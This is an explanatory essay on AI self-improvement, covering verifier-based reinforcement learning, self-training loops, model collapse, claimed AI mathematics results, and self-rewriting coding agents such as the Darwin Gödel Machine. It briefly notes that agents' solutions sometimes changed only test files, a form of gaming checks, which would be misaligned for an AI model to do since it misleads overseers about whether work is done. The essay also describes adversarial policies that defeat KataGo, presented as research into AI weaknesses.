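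One widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to DeepSeekMath, a project of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training procedure then scores each attempt relative to the others:

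score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts are right, so the average reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right attempt scores 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one scores −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Gradient descent then makes the tokens in right attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to the scores. When the verifier checks only the final answer, every token in an attempt gets the same score, so a wrong step in an attempt that reached the right answer also becomes more likely.

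| Right attempts out of 8 | Score of each right attempt | Score of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large positive score. But if all eight attempts fail, each reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. (The standard deviation is also zero, so in practice the formula includes a tiny added number to avoid dividing by zero.) *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model therefore learns least from the problems it most needs to learn from. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time. With a 0.1% chance, they all fail 99% of the time.

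### More ability, or more reliable ability?

A model that learns only from its own successes might just learn to repeat what it could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1% chance per attempt therefore has a 92% chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts.

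Yue and colleagues compared models with between 7 and 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning, on problems in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly everything the trained model could.

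With that many attempts, a model might guess the right number after bad reasoning. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in a set of school maths questions. Each model had solved 25 of these. The base model had given at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. The researchers found the same overall pattern in coding, where a lucky guess would have to pass every unit test. They also found that training a small model on a stronger model's solutions raised its results at every number of attempts, so the small models could learn more than reinforcement learning was teaching them.

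The main opposing evidence came from ProRL, a project at the chipmaker Nvidia that continued reinforcement learning for much longer and reported that this extended the range of problems models could solve. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, retested its models in *The Invisible Leash?* with up to thousands of attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the first version was right 96% of the time on one attempt, against 12% for the starting model, yet both solved every puzzle given 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the first version kept its lead even at the largest number of attempts tested, so not all the gains came from solving the same problems more reliably.

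Part of this dispute is about what "could already do" means. Wu and colleagues note that a language model gives every possible text, including every correct proof, a probability above zero. In that strict sense, every solution was already possible before training, so what matters is whether anyone could find it in a realistic number of attempts. A few thousand attempts is a generous allowance for a problem with a verifier, but it doesn't help when nobody can tell which attempt is right.

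Greater reliability can also let a model solve new problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length. If a proof has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the proof about once in 70,000 attempts. At 98% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now often solve a problem that it almost never solved before.

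The losses may come from continued training on problems the model can already solve. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observe that a model that gets a problem right once in eight attempts would almost certainly solve it within 256. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, but it still narrows the range of methods the model uses. Extending the training of a 7-billion-weight model from 5 passes through the problems to 20 raised its average single-attempt score on two benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

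They then followed problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable, which hid the gain. When they trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the original model's level on the harder benchmarks. The model could learn from these problems because their scoring rule penalises every wrong attempt, whereas GRPO gives no score when every attempt in a group fails. A refined version of their method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but barely changed it on three other benchmarks. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the model solved three more than before.

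Cai and colleagues instead gave the model some help from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they found problems at or just beyond the edge of the model's ability, trained it on about 20 worked solutions from the teacher, and then resumed GRPO. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The retrained models succeeded in 226 of the 538 cases where the original model had failed a problem, but they failed in 38 cases where the original had succeeded. Because the method relies on a teacher, these gains aren't clean evidence that a model can go beyond its limits alone. The effects of ordinary training also varied widely between models. It raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7% for one model and lowered it from 20% to 10% for another.

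More controlled experiments suggest when such training helps. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains only when the earlier training had left room for improvement and the new problems were difficult but within reach. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that models learned to combine skills in new ways if they already had the separate skills. In one of its tests, a small model that learned the component skills first and then practised combining them by reinforcement learning got 36.9% of unfamiliar cases right, compared with 10.5% for a model trained directly on worked examples of the combinations.

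Entirely new operations are harder to learn than new combinations of familiar ones. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write simulations of bouncing objects. It solved 60–70% of problems that combined features it had seen only separately, such as a rotating box that also moves, but remained near zero on problems with a new kind of motion, such as paths that repeat perfectly. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that practising basic data-structure skills helped little on a task that needed an operation the model hadn't practised.

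Studies of the models' internals also report different results. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changed the probabilities of a model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features associated with reasoning, which were undetectable early in training and clearly present at the end. These findings are compatible because the two studies looked at different things.

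Yue and colleagues seem to have been right that the training they studied mostly makes occasional successes dependable and loses some rare ones. Their stronger claim, that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, now looks doubtful. The limit depends on which problems the model practises, how the training scores failures and how many attempts count as realistic. Nearly all this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion weights, trained with far less computation than AI companies use for their best systems. Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger training runs would produce models that surpass the base model.

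### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a good way to test the effects of larger runs, because a proof can be hard to find but much easier to check. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, scoring 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, three former medallists graded the proofs, and OpenAI credited general advances in reinforcement learning and heavy use of computation while the model was answering. However, Olympiad problems have known solutions and are meant to be solvable in a few hours.

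OpenAI has since moved on to unsolved problems. In September 2026, it claimed that a model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October, it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each family answers one problem, OpenAI published results for a little over 9% of the problems. An average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service.

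The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and an answer to a question in operator algebras that dates from the 1940s. Another manuscript claims that a function central to the Riemann hypothesis has no zeros in a certain region, which would be a weaker version of the hypothesis. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that this result did not come from the procedure used for most of the others, and that people edited the write-up.

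Much of the checking so far has been automatic, using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Such a check is very strong evidence that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and that the result is new and worth having. Human readers have to check the other proofs, and OpenAI acknowledges that some may contain errors. On 7 October, a day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, leaving 719, and revised 14 others.

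No one has yet independently confirmed the major results. OpenAI consulted a panel of mathematicians about how to publish the work, but the panel has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the panel had asked AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computation behind such results. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI released overall estimates of computation but not the prompts or the figures for individual problems.

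The missing prompts matter because OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt. The Navier–Stokes work used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that people should treat claims about single-agent solutions as unverified until others can use the model and replicate them. His doubt is about how the model found the proofs, but a proof that passes a sound check is correct however many attempts or hints the model needed.

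If even a modest share of these results holds up, the model has done more than average its teachers' work, because no teacher had the answers. The experiments on combining skills suggest that it might still have found them by combining known techniques at great length. That would be significant, since much of human mathematics also consists of new combinations of known techniques. Mathematicians will need much longer to decide whether any of the proofs contains a really new idea than to check the steps.

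### Superhuman programs that people can beat

Go programs have been superhuman for longer than any mathematical system, so people have had more time to look for their weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported the most striking one, in KataGo, a leading open-source program that learned mainly by self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did. The researchers kept KataGo's weights fixed and trained another program solely to beat it.

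The winning strategy leads KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, which the attacker slowly surrounds. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until the ring can't be saved. More computation didn't remove the weakness, since the attack could still succeed when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs.

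KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from these attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the attack won 65% of its games against the KataGo of December 2023. The developers added positions from the newer attacks in February 2024, but the researchers trained another attacker, which used a bigger, oblong ring and won 56% of its games against the KataGo of May 2024, even with a fairly large search. The researchers also tried other defences, including repeated rounds of attack and retraining and a different type of network, and newly trained attackers beat those too. The defences made the attacks harder to find and less successful, but as of mid-2024 nobody had removed the weakness, even though the researchers describe these positions as easy for a person to handle correctly.

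Self-play probably left this gap because a program learns mainly about positions it reaches when playing itself. If neither side ever tries to surround a large ring, no game reveals that the program misjudges it. The verifier, which was the rules of Go, would have given the correct winner every time. The program had apparently learned a way of judging groups of stones that worked in ordinary games but failed on a shape that rarely came up, much like the narrow rules researchers have found inside language models.

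KataGo is still superhuman in that it beats the best people who play normally. That is strong evidence of skill in the positions that normal games produce, but much weaker evidence of skill in the unusual positions an opponent might seek out. How much this matters depends on the use. If a model fails on nine out of ten mathematical problems, a reliable check can discard the failed proofs. An agent that runs unattended may have no such check to catch its worst mistake before it does harm.

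## What happens when a model trains on its own output

Developers can also use a check that discards failed answers to choose what a model learns from next. In the usual loop, the model generates answers, developers keep those that pass the check, and further training makes similar answers more likely. The retrained model then starts another round. GRPO is one version of this loop. The model wrote most of the training text itself, so any real improvement depends on what the check adds.

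### Four versions of the loop

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to teach a model step-by-step reasoning from questions that came with answers but no explanations. They gave ten worked examples to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and had it write out its reasoning for thousands of other questions. They kept the reasoning that ended in the known answer, trained a fresh copy of GPT-J on it, and repeated the process with the new model. A model learns nothing this way from questions it gets wrong, so for those questions they gave it the answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to that answer, and removed the hint before training.

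On multiple-choice questions about everyday life, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 72.5%, compared with 60% for GPT-J trained directly on the answers. On school maths problems, it rose only from 3.1% to 10.7% over 46 rounds. Without hints, accuracy stops improving when the model solves no new training questions.

STaR gets outside information from a set of known answers, but it uses them to check only the model's final answer, not its reasoning. With five choices, a random guess is right 20% of the time, so some bad reasoning gets into the training set. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, reports that this kind of training often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answer is right.

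In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on answers it had written and graded itself. They first trained Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer out of five, which they had checked against human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded them, and training made the best-graded answer more likely relative to the worst-graded one.

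When GPT-4 judged the answers, the model beat GPT-4 Turbo in 9.9% of comparisons after the initial training, 15.4% after one round of training on its own grades and 20.4% after two. It also became a slightly better judge. It agreed with people about which of two answers was better 78.7% of the time at first and 81.7% at the end. However, its answers more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues note that longer answers tend to get better ratings. Its score on school maths problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. The researchers expected the gains to level off eventually but stopped too early to see when.

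*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had a model set its own problems. The model writes a short Python program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. Running the code shows whether the answer is right. The reward for setting a problem is 1 minus the model's success rate on it, or 0 if the model always or never solves it. A problem it solves in one of four attempts gives a reward of 0.75.

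A coding model with seven billion weights raised its average score on coding and maths benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. Its maths score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programs. A model with three billion weights gained 5.7 points overall, and one with 14 billion gained 13.2. On tasks like those they had practised, the two larger models were still improving after about 200 training steps, when the smallest seemed to level off. Each model gave only one answer per benchmark problem, so these scores don't show whether the models learned to solve new problems or became more reliable on ones they could already sometimes solve.

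The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to this stage of training. The base models had already learned from a great deal of human text, and the researchers chose the three kinds of problem. The outside information comes from the Python interpreter, which supplies correct outputs the model might not have been able to work out.

Later projects extend the method. *LongZero* (2026) applies it to questions about long documents, where the model must also write the document and keep it consistent with the question and answer. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes an earlier system, R-Zero, that relied only on the model's own judgments of its answers. The paper's own method adds a little human guidance to keep the problems from drifting or becoming too alike.

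Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write something like study notes. Their system, SEAL, gives the model a passage and asks it to list implications. SEAL then updates the model's weights by briefly training it on the passage and these notes, and the model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The researchers kept the notes that led to the best results and trained the model to write more like them.

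Training on the passage alone raised accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%. Adding the model's own notes raised it to 39.7%, and using notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, raised it to 46.3%. After two rounds of training to write better notes, the small model reached 47.0%, and further rounds added little. As it trained on more passages, its accuracy on earlier ones gradually fell.

In a second experiment, a smaller model also chose how to train itself on visual puzzles, including the step size and the number of passes through the data. Its choices led to the right answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before it practised choosing. The test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers picked because a model of this kind could solve them with the right settings.

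SEAL needs both the passages and questions with known answers. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), notes that a model's instructions for changing itself could in principle be any program. Both projects limit these instructions to training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies.

### The generation–verification gap

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) offer a way to predict whether such a loop can work. They define the generation–verification gap as the accuracy of the answers that pass the judge minus the accuracy of all the answers. If the gap is zero or negative, training on the answers that pass can't be expected to help.

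Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability p, and its judge accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. Then

share of kept answers that are right = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

If a model is right 40% of the time and a judge is 80% accurate on both right and wrong answers, then out of 100 answers the judge accepts 32 of the 40 right ones and 12 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 44 accepted answers, 32 (73%) are right, which is 33 percentage points higher than the model's original 40%.

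| Accuracy of the judge | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share of kept answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16 | 36 | 31% |
| 50% | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| 60% | 24 | 24 | 50% |
| 80% | 32 | 12 | 73% |
| 90% | 36 | 6 | 86% |

A judge that is no better than chance throws away half the answers and leaves the share of correct ones at 40%. Overall accuracy can mislead, because a judge that called every answer wrong would be 60% accurate here but would keep no answers. The share of correct answers rises only if the judge keeps correct answers at a higher rate (a) than wrong ones (b).

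Song and colleagues had models of many sizes answer each question 128 times and judge their own answers, then measured the gap in accuracy between the answers a model rated highly and all its answers. The smallest models showed no gap on maths problems with nearly every judging method tried. With a reliable judging method, the gap as a share of the room left for improvement grew steadily with the computation used to train the base model.

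On trivia questions, the gap was under one percentage point at every model size, even for a model that got 41% of them right. This makes sense because a model that never learned a fact has little basis for recognising it. In Sudoku, checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in, but this helps only if the model can do the check, and only the largest models had a sizeable gap on four-by-four puzzles. One of them solved 8.8% of the puzzles, while 25.8% of the solutions it accepted were right.

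A model can also skip the separate judging step and take the answer it gives most often. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found a positive gap with this method on three test sets. Like lowering the temperature, the method fails when the most common answer is wrong.

### Why the gains run out

If a judge stayed 80% accurate and the model learned perfectly from the kept answers, accuracy in the example would rise from 40% to 73%, then to 91% and 98%. Song and colleagues instead found that the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 to 72 billion weights. Some of the first-round improvement came from two of the models learning to put their answers in the required format, rather than from better reasoning.

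The hopeful calculation assumes that the judge makes independent mistakes in every round. Suppose instead that the 100 answers are all attempts at one question, and the judge always accepts the same 12 wrong ones and rejects the same eight right ones. After one round, the model produces only answers that the judge accepts, so the gap is zero, although only 73% of the answers are right. The model has also lost the eight right answers that the judge didn't recognise. Song and colleagues saw a similar loss of variety. Over successive rounds, their models solved more problems when allowed a few attempts but fewer when allowed many, and they suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers.

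*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a theoretical account of the method, in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. In the simplest case, a round of training that fits this reward exactly has the same effect as setting the temperature to 0.5. In the earlier chess example, two such rounds would raise the most popular move from 40% to 93%, whether or not it was the best. This makes the model's best guesses more dependable, but it doesn't help the model find out which of them are wrong.

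This limit doesn't apply equally to all four systems. Python's checks don't become less reliable as a model improves, so Absolute Zero can keep its gap as long as the model finds useful problems to set. The weakest version uses the model as the only judge, and the small gains in maths that Yuan and colleagues reported are consistent with this. Their judge improved with the model, which could keep the gap open longer, but two rounds are too few to tell.

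### Model collapse

The best-known warning about training on generated data comes from a 2024 *Nature* paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who studied a loop in which nothing checked the output. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated this for several generations. Rare material disappeared first, and later models repeated themselves or wrote nonsense. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this decline model collapse.

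Chance alone can start the process. Suppose a word makes up one in every thousand words, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates a thousand words to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that the word won't appear. If it doesn't, the successor doesn't learn to use it, and no later generation can recover it from generated text. In larger datasets, the same thing happens to rarer words and patterns.

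Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that developers don't normally throw away their real data. In their experiments, models trained on the original data plus everything generated since didn't collapse. They also proved that, for a simple statistical model, the error in this case stays below a fixed limit. Shumailov's group had also found that the damage was much milder when they kept 10% of the original data in every generation.

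Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, use a formula that helps explain this. If a fraction α of the training data is real in each round and the rest comes from the latest model, then

share of the original error that remains = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αₜ)

With 10% real data in every round, 35% of the original error remains after ten rounds and 12% after twenty. The error can keep falling towards zero even if the real share does too. If developers keep the original data and add an equally large generated batch each round, the real share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on, and a tenth of the error remains after nine rounds. If the share falls faster, from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, about half the error never goes away. The formula ignores the random losses described above, so it is only a rough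 guide.

Model collapse therefore seems a poor reason to expect self-training to fail in general. It happens when generated data replaces real data and nobody filters the result, which developers have good reason to avoid. However, keeping the real data only stops a model from getting worse, so any improvement has to come from something else.

### Can a closed loop add knowledge?

Zenil and colleagues argue that nothing in a closed loop makes a model better than its predecessor. A model trained only to reproduce its predecessor's output becomes a copy if training is perfect, and errors in training make it different but not necessarily better. They also rely on the data-processing inequality, a theorem stating that processing data can't add information about the outside world that the data didn't contain, so a model can't learn the result of a measurement by rewriting text that never mentioned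 it.

Both points are correct, but information counts as present under the theorem even when nobody could extract it in practice. The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, so in this sense AlphaGo Zero learned nothing that the rules didn't already contain, yet training made it far more useful than the rules alone. Similarly, SEAL's notes added no information about a passage to what the passage and the model already contained, but they helped the model remember it. Zenil and colleagues accept this kind of gain, and say that when computation is limited, different procedures can make different parts of the same information usable.

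*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) reports a stricter test, because its models began with random weights and never trained on human text. One network wrote programs, a computer ran them, and a second network learned to predict their output. The first network earned rewards for programs whose output suited what the second was currently learning. With more computation, the second network steadily got better at predicting natural data it had never trained on. It may have learned patterns common to programs and natural data, such as repetition. The experiment is evidence against the claim that such training adds nothing useful. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the network can't have learned facts such as who wrote *Hamlet*.

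Zenil and colleagues also tested how close language models come to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and favours the shorter ones. They gave 26 models, the largest with 35 billion weights, sequences of digits generated by small programs. After 24 digits, even the best model trailed a simple rule based on how often each digit had appeared so far. The gap was 4.5 bits, so the model gave the sequence about 1/23 of the probability that the rule did. This is decent evidence that learning to predict text doesn't make a model an ideal predictor. It is much weaker evidence about self-improvement, because the models weren't retrained during the test.

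The paper's subtitle says that self-improvement and the singularity "are not near without symbolic model synthesis", but their proposal is less restrictive than that suggests. They use the term "symbolic model synthesis" for building and testing explicit structures such as programs, equations or causal models, and they say that a neural network that does this counts. They say that two recent commercial systems, Fable and Astra, already include some of it and so are no longer purely statistical language models. This leaves the claim that a self-improving system needs some way to detect its own errors, which seems right but doesn't show that designers can't provide one.

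*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) is more pessimistic about existing systems. It says that current self-improvement consistently levels off, and that model collapse is a loss of information that would affect even a system with perfect knowledge of itself. Song and colleagues also found that improvement levels off in models that judge themselves. The claim about collapse holds only if a model trains mainly on unfiltered output.

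The arguments against closed loops make assumptions that real systems often break. A verifier accepts some outputs and rejects others, so the new model no longer only imitates the old one. Tools such as a Python interpreter carry out calculations that the model would get wrong or never finish, so it can train on consequences of known information that it couldn't reliably work out itself. Web searches and laboratory instruments bring in facts that the model didn't have, so the data-processing inequality no longer limits it to the information it started with. Zenil and colleagues point out that none of this requires people. An agent could run experiments and correct itself with very little human help, and a loop with many people in it could still ignore the evidence.

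A system meant to improve AI often has to test an idea by training a model and seeing whether it gets better. SEAL does this on a very small scale, and scoring one set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds because the system must retrain and test the model each time. Checking a maths answer takes almost no time by comparison. The same kind of test on a large model would take far more computation, so a system could try far fewer ideas.

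## Systems that rewrite their own code and search for better algorithms

Because retraining a model to test every idea takes so much compute, most systems that rewrite themselves edit the scaffold around the model rather than its weights. To find out whether an edit helped, they usually run the new version on a set of tasks. In an older proposal, the machine avoids this trial and error by changing itself only after proving that the change is useful.

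### The Gödel machine

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, from the early 1980s, stored its problem-solving rules as code that it could rewrite and test. According to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed replacing the user's judgment with mathematical proof. The name refers to Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. A Gödel machine starts with two programs, one that works on the task and one that searches for proofs. It also has a set of axioms describing its hardware, its own initial code, whatever its designers know about its surroundings, and its utility function, which is the measure of success it tries to maximise. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove for each one that

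expected utility of switching to the new code now > expected utility of leaving the code as it is

As soon as the machine finds a proof, it carries out the rewrite, which can replace any of its software, including the proof searcher. The rewrite can even replace the utility function, but only if the change is an improvement according to the old one.

A machine that leaves its code unchanged keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber therefore calls the resulting rewrites globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function.

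Some proofs should be easy. Doubling a subroutine's speed is almost certainly worth the moment it takes to install the change, whatever the exact gain in utility. Schmidhuber also imagines an agent with an empty fridge half an hour before the shops close. It can prove that it should leave for the shops now without first working out the best route.

Gödel machines remain impractical mainly because searching for useful proofs takes too much computation. The initial proof searcher tries out small programs that write proofs, and longer programs get a much smaller share of its time. If these programs use ten kinds of instruction, and the shortest program that writes a useful proof is 30 instructions long, that program gets one part in 10³⁰ of the time. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 30,000 years to give it a single step. An early rewrite could make the search much faster,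 but the machine would have to find that rewrite first. Gödel's theorem is a smaller problem. It implies that some true statements have no proof, and Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove.

Today's AI systems add another difficulty, because the effect of a change depends on the tasks and on what the language model learned in training. A new tool for running tests may help a coding agent in one setup and confuse it in another. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) conclude that proving such a change beneficial is impossible in practice. The model's weights are known, but nobody knows how to use billions of them to prove that the agent will fix more bugs.

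### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their system begins with one coding agent and builds up a family tree of modified versions. The first agent consisted of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and two simple tools. One ran commands, and the other could view or overwrite files, but only whole ones. The system then repeated these steps 80 times:

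1. Archive. The system looks up every working agent it has made so far, along with its test results.
2. Choice of parent. It picks an agent at random, favouring those that score well and have few working children.
3. Self-edit. OpenAI's o1 model reads the agent's code and a log of a task that the agent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a programmer, and the agent carries out the request on its own code.
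4. Test. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a total of 200 on the more expensive of the two benchmarks.
5. Storage. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise, the system discards it.

The choice of parent follows a formula. If an agent solves a share *a* of its tasks and has *n* working children, then

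weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. With three agents in the archive, the chances might be:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.10 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.27 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 11% |

Agent A is the best, but the system has already explored several changes to it, so B is more likely to be the next parent. C could also be chosen, since a weak agent may contain an idea that becomes useful later. A new agent doesn't have to beat its parent to enter the archive. The line that led to the best agent on one benchmark included two versions that scored worse than their parents.

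The researchers used the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of smaller exercises in six programming languages. SWE-bench has known flaws, and Zhang and colleagues think many models had probably seen it in training. The best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the original agent. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, the score rose from 14% to 38%.

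On the full Polyglot benchmark, however, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A smaller gain is to be expected, because choosing the best of many agents on the same 50 tasks favours those that were lucky on them. The SWE-bench result may be somewhat too high for the same reason. The best checked open-source agent that people had designed around the same Claude model scored 51% on the same 200 tasks, so the system had roughly caught up with human designers, though some commercial agents were still better.

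The changes were sensible and fairly ordinary. The system let the agent view selected lines of a file and replace an exact piece of text. It also had the agent attempt a task several times and use a model to choose the best attempt. If a solution changed only the test files, the agent now rejected it and tried again. Repeated attempts take more computation, and the better agents generally cost more to run, so part of the gain came from using the same model more.

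### What the gains depended on

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed or changed them one at a time.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always chooses the highest-scoring agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

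The version in which the original agent made all the edits is the most informative about recursive self-improvement, because the improved agents never edited anything. It still raised the SWE-bench score by 19 percentage points, compared with 30 for the full system, and the Polyglot score by 14 points, compared with 24. More than half of the improvement therefore came from an ordinary search with the same editor throughout, although the rest is consistent with better agents also being better editors. A version without the archive made almost no progress.

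These comparisons have some weaknesses. Each version made the same number of edits, but the full system took two weeks and about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench, while the version without self-improvement and the version without an archive cost about $10,000 each. The full system cost more partly because it produced more promising agents, which are tested on more tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its results there don't appear to come from one lucky run. Polyglot was much cheaper to repeat, since testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $5, compared with $350 on SWE-bench.

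The researchers also tested whether the improved scaffolds would work with other models and on the other benchmark.

| The agent evolved on | Test | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
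| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench transferred well. It did nearly as well on Polyglot as the agent that had evolved there, and it helped a newer Claude model even more than the model it had evolved with. The agent that evolved on Polyglot hardly helped the two Claude models. Zhang and colleagues cite both sets of results as evidence that the improvements are general, but a gain of just over one point is very weak evidence. The agents used OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the tasks during the Polyglot search, so the system may have been fixing problems that o3-mini had and the Claude models didn't.

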